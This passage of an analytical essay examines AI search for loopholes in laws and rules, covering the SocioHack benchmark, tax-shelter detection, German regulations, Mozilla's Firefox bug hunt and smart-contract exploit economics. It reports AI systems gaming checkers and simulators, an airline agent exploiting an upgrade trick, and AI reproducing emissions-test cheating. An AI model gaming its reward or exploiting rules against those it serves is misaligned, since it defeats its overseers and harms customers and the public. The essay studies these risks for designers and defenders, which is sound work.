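More variety seemed to help. On three of the real rule systems, the researchers changed a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Training matched 70% of the fixes at the original setting, 57% when the model was less random, and 80% when it was more random. This agrees with the argument that searchers who try different things find more, but with ten fixes per system, the results range only from 17 to 24 fixes out of 30, so chance could explain much of the difference.

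The researchers repeated the training with four other models, which matched 46% to 52% of the historical fixes, so more than one model can rediscover loopholes. These results don't show that training helped, because none of the four did as well as plain sampling with the original model. A fair comparison would need plain sampling from the same four models.

On the fictional systems, training did 8.5 points worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues suggest that each of these systems is built around one planted loophole, so there is little left to find once the model has found it. Real rules have several weaknesses that interact, which leaves more for training to find. This explanation is plausible, but training had an advantage in only one of the three sets, since evolutionary search did slightly better on the planted loopholes.

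Another result favors training. When the researchers trained a model on the real rules and tested it on the other two sets, its best version scored more than 15 points higher than models trained directly on those sets. On the fictional set, that would also put it ahead of plain sampling. The model may have learned something general about looking for loopholes. However, the researchers saved several versions during training and picked the best after seeing the scores, so the figure overstates how well a typical version would do.

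### Searching or remembering?

The answer key contains only loopholes that people had found and regulators had fixed. A perfect score would show that a model can find all the loopholes people found, but not that it can find new ones. It also wouldn't show that the model had worked them out itself, because most have been discussed in news reports, forums and policy documents that may have been in its training data.

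A trained model's plan for buying airline tickets, the example that Liu and colleagues examine most closely, illustrates the problem. The plan recommends "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler buys a cheap ticket to a more distant city and gets off at a stop on the way. It advises taking only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Travelers have shared this advice for years. The plan also suggests booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead in a private browser window, which is an ordinary shopping tip.

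This one plan matched nine of the ten historical fixes, which suggests that the standard for a match was loose. One of the nine fixes concerned audits of the fuel surcharges that airlines add to fares. The plan's only advice about these surcharges was that travelers should include them when comparing prices. A careful shopper would do that anyway, and it doesn't exploit weak audits.

A second example is the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law on generic drugs. It lets the maker of a brand-name drug delay approval of a generic version for 30 months by filing a lawsuit. Companies obtained several of these delays in a row until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Brand-name companies also paid generic makers to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that these payments could be challenged under competition law. In SocioHack, fixes for these two practices emerged in the same order.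 Later rounds led to limits on "product hopping", where a company moves patients to a slightly changed drug to avoid competition. Congress had considered such limits but not enacted them by 2026.

Liu and colleagues treat the last step as evidence that a model can go beyond the historical record. That step went beyond the enacted law but not beyond public debate, since anyone who had read about drug patents could have listed the same three practices, probably in the same order. Liu and colleagues describe the match in timing as a tendency, not a guarantee.

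The fictional set is the best evidence that the model did not rely only on memory. It could not have memorized news coverage of loopholes in an interstellar alliance, yet plain sampling matched more of the fixes in the fictional set than in the real systems. The model must have been able to work from the rules it was given. However, the planted loopholes followed well-known patterns, and the people who checked them made sure that a searcher could find them, which is not guaranteed for real loopholes.

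A stronger test would use rules whose loopholes became public only after a model's training ended. Researchers could give the model the original text, record its plans, and compare them with the fixes that regulators made later. Tax authorities can take years to respond, so the test would be slow, but the model could not have memorized the answers. The test would still miss loopholes that nobody had noticed.

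### How far to trust the scores

AI models did most of the marking in SocioHack, so Liu and colleagues compared their decisions with those of people. To check the marking against the answer key, they took 100 pairs, each consisting of a plan and a historical fix. The AI judge had labeled half of the pairs as matches. People rejected three of those 50 matches and found four more among the 50 pairs the judge had rejected. The judge and the people therefore agreed on 93% of the pairs, which is good, especially since the two human annotators initially agreed on only 83% and needed a third person to settle the rest.

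The judge wrongly credited some plans that did what the fix required. One plan removed pre-ticked boxes, and the judge matched it to a fix that banned them. A company following that plan would already comply with the later rule, so it would not be exploiting the loophole that the rule closed.

Another worry is that a trained model might learn to tailor its plans to the simulator instead of exploiting the rules, as AlphaEvolve learned to exploit its checkers. People accepted about 90% of the simulator's decisions about which actions a plan contained. The researchers also showed the trained model pairs of plans, and it couldn't reliably predict which would score higher. They took this as evidence that it wasn't tailoring its plans to the simulator.

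That inference is weak, because a search can exploit a flaw without being able to describe or predict it. The aircraft-braking programs evolved in 1997 exploited a number overflow in their simulator, but they couldn't have predicted anything about it. The matches with historical fixes are better evidence, because the fixes came from outside the simulation. The point totals are hard to interpret. In a social media system, training reached a score about 25 times as high as repeated prompting, but the points don't correspond to any amount of money or harm.

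SocioHack's figures for new loopholes need even more caution. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's plans for the real rules matched no fix in the answer key, as did about a third of its plans for each of the other sets. They call this share the "novel true positive rate", but a plan can fail to match a known fix because it is new, is impractical or wouldn't work at all. An AI judge rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans at an average of 2.8 out of 4 for the real rules and 1.9 for the fictional ones. No lawyer or regulator confirmed that the unmatched plans were loopholes.

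### Fixes that cover too little

SocioHack also simulates Kane's cycle of patched rules and new loopholes, with an AI model writing the patches. The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the real rule systems. In most of them, the highest score came early, but the model being trained kept finding strategies that the simulation counted as new loopholes. By the end, the simulation had recorded 65 loopholes and 54 fixes for the airline rules, and 64 loopholes and 58 fixes for the drug patent rules.

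Many of the fixes banned the visible part of an exploit but left in place what made it work. Later plans used much the same method, reworded to comply with the fixes. A ban on moving to the next space on Market Street would have the same weakness. Part of the apparent cycle may therefore be due to the AI's poorly written fixes, and a better designer might have closed several of these loopholes at once.

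The fixes had some effect. In the final round, no plans passed in four of the five systems, and 17% passed in the airline system. If passing means complying with all the rules so far, the model had by then become quite bad at finding legal plans. But a round contains only a few plans, and an exploiter could try far more. The experiment also could not measure how much so many fixes would harm ordinary users, such as an airline passenger with an innocent reason for missing a flight.

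Multiplying all the penalties in the scoring system by factors of up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. This is probably because many penalties applied to bad outcomes that a successful loophole avoids, such as having an account suspended. Likewise, a $1,000 fine for staying more than two hours on Market Street would not affect a driver who moves every two hours.

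### Loopholes that nobody had recorded

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested whether advanced language models could find new loopholes in real US tax law. In separate tasks, the models had to check whether a tax-saving strategy worked, fill in missing parts of one, and devise a complete one from scratch. The paper reports that a model devised an entirely new strategy. This is closer to Schneier's forecast than SocioHack is, since the model worked with the actual tax code, whose ambiguity he had expected to make the task difficult.

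Finding one new strategy shows that a model can discover them, but not how often it does. A model that finds one in 100 attempts would be far more important than one that needs a million. It is also hard to establish that a tax strategy is new. KPMG didn't register its tax products with the IRS, so an unpublished scheme may still be in an accounting firm's files. The tax authority would benefit from learning about such a scheme whether or not it was new.

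Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies such as this one used carefully designed prompts to get models to look for loopholes, whereas SocioHack's model received only a scoring system. A tax firm that wanted loopholes would ask for them directly, so the earlier studies are more relevant to deliberate exploiters. SocioHack is more relevant to a company that gives an AI a target without considering how the AI will reach it.

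In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts announced in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that they had used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law. To their knowledge, nobody had recorded any of them before. They published a selection that they believed would do no serious harm if exploited.

The published examples all involve Article 80 of the German constitution. Parliament often passes laws that let the government settle details by regulation. Article 80 requires each such regulation to cite the provisions that authorize it, so that the government stays within the powers parliament gave it. Any part of a regulation that the cited provisions don't authorize is void.

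One example is a July 2026 amendment to the regulation on occupational diseases. It made most of the papers of an expert council confidential, even after the council has finished discussing them. Ringe and Folkerts argue as follows:

1. The government's power to regulate the details of the council's status and organization comes from subsection 1a of a section in Germany's social code.
2. The amendment cites only subsection 1 of that section, which deals with designating diseases.
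3. The confidentiality rule therefore lacks the citation that the constitution requires, and may be void.

If Ringe and Folkerts are right, someone who wants to see the papers could argue that the confidentiality rule doesn't apply. A reader can check the citations in a few minutes, so this claim is better supported than most of SocioHack's unmatched plans. The legal conclusion is less certain, and Ringe and Folkerts write only that the rule "may" be void. The government could reply that citing subsection 1 is enough, because subsection 1a requires it to regulate these details "in the regulation under subsection 1". Ringe and Folkerts might answer that the power itself is still in subsection 1a. Only a German court can settle the question.

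Judging the argument's strength would require a specialist in German constitutional law. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) presented the work as a demonstration of what he had forecast. But he quoted the claims without reporting any independent check, and described the work as "still in its early stages".

The German examples also differ from a scheme like SC2, which required someone to imagine an unusual transaction that combined several rules. A searcher can find missing citations by running the same check on every regulation, which is whether each provision has a basis in the laws that the regulation cites. Few people would want to read thousands of regulations to find an occasional error, but a language model can do it cheaply. A hundred such finds might therefore come from one human idea applied a hundred times, which would demonstrate scale more than originality. The government's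 drafters could run the same check before they publish a regulation.

### What courts absorb

Ringe and Folkerts concede at the start of their article that courts neutralize most exploits of this kind by interpreting the law, and that few vulnerabilities come to light. They expect AI to uncover more vulnerabilities but not to change how courts handle them. Judges could still reject clever arguments, and anti-abuse standards would still apply to tax schemes, but there might be many more arguments to reject.

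Suppose people now try ten new exploits a year in some area of law, and courts reject nine. If AI increases the number to 1,000 and courts reject the same share, 100 will succeed. Even if the additional exploits are worse and courts reject 99% of them, about 11 will succeed instead of one. Courts would also have 100 times as many cases to decide, so tax disputes like the Schotts', which already take many years, would take even longer.

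Some exploits work without a favorable ruling. BLIPS cost the government money for as long as nobody audited the buyers, and a void regulation can disrupt an agency while lawyers argue about it. This is why Sadler and Sherburn limited their definition to flaws with an immediate effect. Schneier warned in a 2021 essay that no system of government could cope with hundreds of newly discovered tax loopholes.

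Most of the loopholes an AI finds might never reach a court. In 2001, KPMG was aiming for 150 new ideas, which its specialists and risk department had to review. The same staff couldn't have reviewed 15,000 ideas from an AI. Ideas that are easy to generate are most useful to someone who can also check them easily, so a missing citation is a more attractive target than an elaborate partnership. Better AI legal analysis would make checking easier, but a firm that relied on it would still risk losing in court.

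### From a finding to a profit

None of these studies documented anyone gaining from a loophole that an AI system had found. Liu and colleagues ran SocioHack only in simulation and submitted nothing to any agency, company or market. The airline customer in τ²-bench was imaginary, and Ringe and Folkerts described only potential exploits. DoNotPay is still the closest example of actual use, and it gave a very large number of drivers access to existing grounds for appeal.

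Public evidence would probably lag behind actual use. Someone who finds a profitable tax strategy has good reason not to publish it or disclose that an AI helped. The Cash WinFall groups played for six years before most of the public heard about them. The first clear signs of AI-generated tax schemes might be unusually many disclosures to the British tax authority, or an investigation in which a promoter has to hand over its records, as KPMG did. Such records could show whether the scheme came from the AI or the AI only helped with the paperwork.

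Schneier expected the benefits to go mostly to the powerful. He thought an AI would find a new tax loophole because a wealthy person wanted to pay less tax. He also pointed out that people exploit rules less than they could because they lack time, fear punishment and want to protect their reputations. AI removes much of the time constraint, but the other two remain if a person has to decide whether to use what the AI has found, since that person could still face a penalty or a scandal.

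They matter less if nobody makes that decision. Schneier used the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier argued that an AI told to maximize performance and pass the tests might find the same solution without anyone at the company realizing it. The τ²-bench case was similar on a smaller scale. An agent with access to a real booking system could have found the upgrade trick and carried it out in one conversation, without involving a specialist, risk department or buyer.

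Liu and colleagues worry about companies training models on the results of such work. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100,000 requests a month, and its developer rewards it for satisfied customers. If the agent finds the upgrade trick in ten conversations and those customers are pleased, training would make the trick more common, just as SocioHack's training reinforced its highest-scoring plans. The airline might first notice when its sales of flexible tickets fell. Its staff could then change the policy, but they would have to work out which of the agent's many behaviors had caused the fall.

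## 2022 to 2026: designers use the same search before release

Rule designers can also use AI search and, unlike exploiters, they can search a rule while it is still a private draft and change it when they find a loophole. The Market Street council could make a million attempts to get around its parking rule and fix the loopholes it found before putting up the signs. Drivers would then face a rule with its easier loopholes already closed. If designers did this routinely, AI search might help them more than it helps exploiters.

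Designers face two obstacles to using the same search. Law is hard for computers to convert into a form they can search reliably, and designers often gain less from a search than exploiters do.

### A spell checker for tax shelters

*Shelter Check*, a December 2022 paper by the law professor Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed an AI system that would search the tax law for ways to minimize tax, so that Congress or the Treasury could close them before anyone used them. Van Durme called it "a spell checker, but for tax shelters" in remarks reprinted by BigDATAwire (2023). He wanted it to read a proposed change and warn lawmakers about side effects elsewhere in the tax code. One way to do this would be to search the law both with and without the change. The drafters would be responsible for any scheme that appeared only with the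 change.

Such a tool could be useful even if it analyzed tax law poorly. In Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023), Holzenberger argued that a system weaker than a law clerk could still process more text than people could in a lifetime. Suppose a tax code has 1,400 provisions, which make about a million pairs, and 100 of those pairs create a loophole. A lawyer who studies 1,000 random pairs and recognizes 20% of the loopholes among them will find 0.02 on average, or 0.2 if experience makes her ten times better at choosing pairs. A program that recognizes only 2% of the loopholes but checks all million pairs will find two on average. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs, someone will have to separate those two from about 10,000 false alarms.

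Exploiters can build the same tool. *Shelter Check* warned that if large accounting or law firms built one first, there could be a "huge, silent hit to the treasury". When GPT-4 was new, Van Durme said that his team was making progress but could not yet easily reproduce a tax professional's judgments with high accuracy. He said a better-funded corporate effort could be moving faster, according to Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*.

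The three researchers had predicted that AI would produce tax strategies from the legal texts alone, without internal IRS data or hand-coded law. They returned to this forecast in an article whose title states the result, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025). If the legal texts are enough, the government's private data gives it no special advantage in the search, because anyone can read the tax code.

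### Turning tax law into logic

Holzenberger also worked on a system that does need the law in coded form. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) tested a prototype on the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, a scheme companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

In the prototype's version, an American company with a valuable patent sets up an Irish company and has it managed from Bermuda. Ireland followed the British legal tradition of basing a company's tax residence on where its managers were, so the Irish company could count as Bermudan for tax. The Irish company licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the companies that sell the product. The payments for these licenses move the profit toward Bermuda. The Dutch company is included because payments between the Netherlands and places like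 Bermuda fall under favorable tax rules.

The prototype searches for such schemes as follows:

1. It describes a situation as a list of facts, such as where each company operates, where its managers are, and who owns or rents the patent.
2. Three actions can change the facts: founding a subsidiary, licensing the patent and transferring it. The researchers wrote the legal conditions for each action in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and labeled each rule with the law it came from.
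3. The patent earns $700 million a year in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland, provided that a company there has the right to use it. Whoever grants a license can take 90% of the other company's revenue.
4. The program works out each company's tax, applying a deduction or exemption whenever the facts meet its conditions. If several apply, it takes the most valuable one.
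5. The search examines about 50,000 situations. It starts with those a few steps from the beginning and gives increasing weight to those with high profits after tax.

One rule in the paper gives a tax reduction to a holding company that is based in Ireland but not managed from there. In Prolog, its three conditions become `based(Company, ireland)`, `not(managed(Company, ireland))` and `companyType(Company, holding)`, and the program can test any company against them. The license payments can be calculated just as mechanically. Of the $300 million earned in Germany, $270 million goes to the Dutch company, which passes $243 million to the company managed from Bermuda.

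The prototype offers a way to find a loophole without knowing in advance what it looks like. Fratrič and colleagues compared only plans that earned revenue in all four countries, so every plan did the same business. If the tax system treated equal business equally, the plans should all have kept about the same profit. Instead, profits fell in steps when the researchers sorted the plans by profit, and each step suggested a different kind of tax structure. Plans in the most profitable group used a Dutch provision about 2.9 times each, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

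That pointed to the Dutch half of the scheme. The Irish half was harder to see in the totals, so the researchers had a second program learn rules that separated the most profitable plans from the rest. In the main pattern it found, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent through a Dutch company.

A legislature would still have to be careful about banning every plan that matched the learned rules. About one in six of the plans the rules flagged was not among the most profitable, and the rules seem to have caught only 67% of the most profitable plans. (The paper lists 67% as the share of ordinary plans that the rules correctly left alone, but its other scores make sense only if it swapped those two figures.) Fratrič and colleagues recommended restricting only the most severe cases and leaving the wording of any new law to people.

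### Why translation is the bottleneck

The prototype rediscovered a scheme that tax lawyers already knew, using about a dozen legal sources that the researchers had chosen with that scheme in mind. This shows that a search can assemble a complicated loophole once somebody has supplied the right sources. A tool for checking new laws would need many more sources, because nobody would know in advance which ones mattered. Fratrič and colleagues also tried using language models to translate rules into logic, but even the larger models weren't good enough.

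Suppose a model translates each provision correctly 95% of the time. If a scheme depends on six provisions, the chance that all six are right is 74%, which may be tolerable. But a tax code of 10,000 provisions would contain about 500 mistakes, and a search for low tax would tend to pick them out. If the model leaves the upper limit off a deduction, the program will treat the deduction as unlimited, and it will appear more valuable than any real loophole. AlphaEvolve exploited its checkers in much the same way. Most of the supposed loopholes the search lists might be translation errors.

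Even a perfect translator would have to choose between readings of an ambiguous rule. Fratrič and colleagues let users add different interpretations of a rule and run the search on each, which suits tax law, where advisers and officials often disagree. But 20 provisions with two plausible readings each would give over a million versions of the law to search.

A designer could avoid much of this work by combining the two methods. A language model could read the ordinary text and propose schemes, and experts could then translate only the few provisions that a promising scheme used. The logic program would check whether the scheme saved tax. This would filter out false alarms, but it would not find schemes that the language model did not propose.

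### Checking every case

A model checker, a program that engineers use to verify software and hardware, works through every situation that its description of a system allows. If it finds no violation, there is none within that description, which no number of random attempts can establish. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro writes about applying this kind of tool to law, an idea he got in a class he taught with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac. He gives the example of Microsoft, which used a model checker to catch faults in device drivers before releasing them. These programs connect Windows to printers and other hardware, and faulty ones had been one cause of the "blue screen" crashes that lost people's work.

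The parking rule is simple enough to check this way. A parked car can be described by two numbers, the hours it has spent in its present space and the hours it has spent on the street that day. Each hour, the driver may stay if the first number is below two, or move to another space, which resets that number to zero. The council adds its purpose as a requirement that no car spend more than two hours a day on the street. The checker tries every sequence and reports one that breaks the requirement, in which the driver stays two hours, moves, and stays another hour. If the council limits total time on the street instead and runs the checker again, the result shows that no sequence breaks the requirement, which a million failed attempts to find one could only have made likely.

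The guarantee covers only what the council described. If nobody included the bylaw on loading, the checker can't find the trick with the box of stock. Someone also has to state the rule's purpose precisely enough for a computer to test, which is easy for hours on a street and much harder for a requirement that a transaction have a real business purpose. The number of situations is another limit, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double it, and 40 facts allow about a trillion. Engineers have ways of reducing that number, but a tax code involves far more than 40 facts.

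Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021, makes the translation of law into code easier to check. Lawyers and programmers together write the code for each passage of law next to its text, so a lawyer can compare the two. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala code follows the same structure. For example, one paragraph of US tax law generally lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and another raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples. In Catala, the second is an exception to the first. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict, which may be a flaw in the drafting.

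Merigoux and his colleagues tried Catala on that provision and on French family benefits, where they found a bug in the official software. The software didn't match the law, so the bug wasn't a loophole. Catala calculates what someone owes or receives under the law and doesn't look for ways to owe less. But a loophole search needs an accurate calculator, and tax and benefit formulas are the easiest part of the law to build one for.

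### What happened at Firefox

Software doesn't need translating, so it offers the best evidence so far of what happens when designers search with the same AI as attackers. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began working with Anthropic in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*. Mozilla then built its own search system and later switched to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

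Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a search in which each job concentrated on one file. Mozilla essentially told the model that the file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Only a few months earlier, open source projects had mostly known AI bug reports as plausible nonsense that took almost no effort to produce and a lot of time to answer. Requiring a test helps with this problem because a model that has to make the program fail can throw out many of its own wrong guesses. After the search, engineers removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was, and wrote and tested the fixes.

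One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. Some were in code that automated tools had tested extensively. But Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, according to PC Gamer's *Defenders finally have a chance to win decisively*. If he is right, people had a low but nonzero hit rate on these bugs, and Mythos helped mainly by making a far larger number of skilled attempts than Mozilla could have paid people to make.

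Repairs also increased. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders had reported 41 of those 423. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days. Its account doesn't give the number of confirmed bugs still waiting for a fix, so we can't tell from it whether Mozilla found bugs faster than it fixed them.

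AI may also be less helpful with repairs than with attacks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 real attacks to test AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best scores were 43.7% for exploiting flaws, 37.5% for detecting them and 23.4% for patching them. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a designer who relied on AI for repairs as well as for finding flaws might fall behind attackers.

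Even so, Mozilla argues that defenders will eventually find all the flaws in well-structured software before attackers do, as reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. That could happen if programmers removed old bugs faster than they added new ones. Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox, and it plans to scan each change as developers add it to the code, much like checking every amendment to a tax bill.

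Outside reports could help test the prediction, since they show what other people can find. If outsiders reported 60 bugs next month and Mozilla's own search had already found 45 of them, Mozilla would have found 75% of the reported bugs first. If that share rose month after month, the gap would be closing. A fall in the number of outside reports would be weaker evidence, because outsiders might have stopped looking or started selling their finds.

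The search also showed which old defenses worked. Several researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox, the compartment that confines a web page's code, using variations of one technique. Mozilla then changed the browser's design so that the technique no longer worked, rather than fixing each case. Its logs record many failed attempts by AI models to use that technique. SocioHack's AI-written fixes, by contrast, often banned one version of an exploit but still allowed the next. A designer who has found thousands of flaws can look for shared causes before writing patches.

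### Equal tools, unequal rewards

Designers and exploiters may use the same tool very differently. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built A1, a system that looks for flaws in smart contracts and tests them on a copy of the blockchain. They then asked how valuable a contract must be for scanning it to be profitable.

Suppose attackers and defenders use the same scanner, which costs c per contract. A share ρ of contracts has an exploitable flaw worth V, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker who gets there first takes all of V. In this model, the defender is an outsider who reports the flaw and receives a bounty, a fraction b of its value. Their average profits per scan are

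attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c.

Setting each to zero gives the break-even values:

attacker: V = 2c/ρ

defender: V = 2c/(bρ).

Gervais and Zhou used a cost of $3, a flaw in one contract out of 1,000, and a typical bounty of 10%. An attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth 2 × $3/0.001 = $6,000, and a bounty hunter when it is worth $60,000. Between those amounts, scanning contracts is profitable for attackers but not for bounty hunters.

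The difference also grows over time if each side pays for new scans out of its winnings. An exploit worth $100,000 pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Cheaper scanning wouldn't change this ratio, since at 30 cents a scan attackers would break even at $600 and defenders at $6,000. Gervais and Zhou concluded that the incentives would be equal only if bounties approached the full value of the exploit or defenders could scan for about a tenth of what attackers pay.

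But a bounty hunter is a poor model for a designer. A contract's owner can scan it before putting it online, when there is no race, and avoids the whole loss if the scan finds the flaw. If an attacker would otherwise take V, and the owner would bear the whole loss, the owner gains ρV − c on average from a scan. The owner therefore breaks even when V is c/ρ, half the attacker's break-even value.

| Share of contracts with a flaw | Attacker | Bounty hunter | Owner who scans first |
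|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million | $300,000 |

The owner's column supports searching before release, and Gervais and Zhou suggest offering A1 to project owners. But the owner's advantage depends on who bears the loss. If customers bear 95% of it, the owner's break-even value at the first incidence rises from $3,000 to $60,000, the same as the bounty hunter's. Legislators are usually closer to the owner whose customers bear most of the loss, because they bear little of the cost of a bad tax rule.

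Searching early also matters because attackers don't wait. Gervais and Zhou estimated how long 19 real flaws had existed before anyone exploited them, and simulated whether A1 would have finished its analysis in time. When it started at once, 86% to 89% of the runs finished before the attack. After a week's delay, about 39% did. (The paper's summary gives 6% to 21% for the delayed runs, but those figures also count runs that never found the flaw.)

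Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured scanning costs in a study that Anthropic published in December 2025. They ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. The scans cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. They found two exploitable flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each. Each exploit would have brought in $1,847 on average, for a profit of $109.

A bounty hunter with the same results and a 10% bounty would have earned $369 and lost more than $3,100. For a contract's owner, the value of a scan depends on how much money is at stake. Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a rate of about 0.07%, so if the average loss is $1,847, a $1.22 scan prevents an expected loss of $1.30, barely more than its price. If a flaw would expose $1 million, the same scan prevents an expected loss of about $700. These prices and models date from 2025, and newer Claude models in the study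 needed far fewer tokens, the units of text that users pay for, to produce a successful exploit. Owners of small contracts may therefore soon have as good a reason to scan as owners of large ones, though attackers will also find more small contracts worth attacking.

### From a find to an amendment

Schneier quotes Ringe and Folkerts, who reported the flaws in German law, as concluding that lawmakers would need to harden the legislative process, perhaps by using advanced AI themselves. Buying access to a model would be easier than closing loopholes before release. Designers have to find each loophole, recognize that it is real and amend the rule in time. Suppose they find 95% of the loopholes, recognize 80% of those they find and amend the rule in time for half of those they recognize. They will then close 38% of all the loopholes. Finding 99% instead of 95% raises that only to 40%, while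 amending the rule in time for 90% of the recognized loopholes raises it to 68%.

A designer who makes only a few hundred attempts to satisfy a procedure will still gain little against exploiters who make millions, because under the logarithmic law the gap depends on the ratio of the two sides' attempts. Exploiters will also get better models each year. Mozilla found it trivial to swap in a new model once it had built the rest of its system. A legislature with a similar system could search its existing laws again whenever a stronger model came out, instead of checking each law once.

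The attempts also need to cover what different exploiters want. Fratrič and colleagues gave their program one objective, a multinational company's after-tax profits. That objective didn't reward finding something like BLIPS, whose buyers wanted a paper loss to deduct from other income. SocioHack could serve as an audit tool for designers, but it has the same limit, because its searcher pursues whatever the scoring system rewards. Designers could get a broader list of objectives from outside their office. Groups that respond to a public consultation usually say what they want, and old court cases and disclosed tax schemes show what people have tried. For Market Street, the council could ask every kind of business on the street how it would use a parking space if there were no time limit.

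Someone then has to sort the real results from the false ones. If a search produces 10,000 candidates, 200 of them real, and an expert needs two hours to review each candidate, the review takes 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. An automatic test that rejects 95% of the false candidates cuts this to about 1,400 hours. For Firefox, a crash serves as such a test. For a tax scheme, a program could confirm the arithmetic and the citations, but a specialist would still have to judge whether a court would accept the scheme.

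Someone who finds a real flaw also can't fix it without the power to change the rule. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts. One developer never replied, though an independent rescuer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the other developer, and four days after their agent discovered the flaw in that contract, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. A professor who finds a tax loophole is in a similar position, since only the legislature can amend the statute.

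Legislatures have that authority but often lack the time. Nadu became a broken card because its designers changed the text too late to test it, and a bill can change just as late. A search of last month's draft doesn't cover an amendment that negotiators agreed on the night before the vote. To get much from the tool, a legislature would need a rule that leaves several days between the final text and the vote, and would have to follow it even when its leaders were in a hurry. It would also need time to search again after each round of fixes. If one fix in five opens a new loophole, closing 100 loopholes takes about 125 fixes over several rounds.

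Designers also have to decide how much of the search to publish. Fratrič and colleagues want governments or other organizations to test every new law and put the results in a public database, so that citizens can see what lawmakers missed. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. When a loophole is found in a draft law, publishing it makes it harder to ignore and does little harm if the legislature fixes it before the vote. Once the law is in force, publishing a loophole reveals it to tax advisers, who may have years to use it before the legislature acts.
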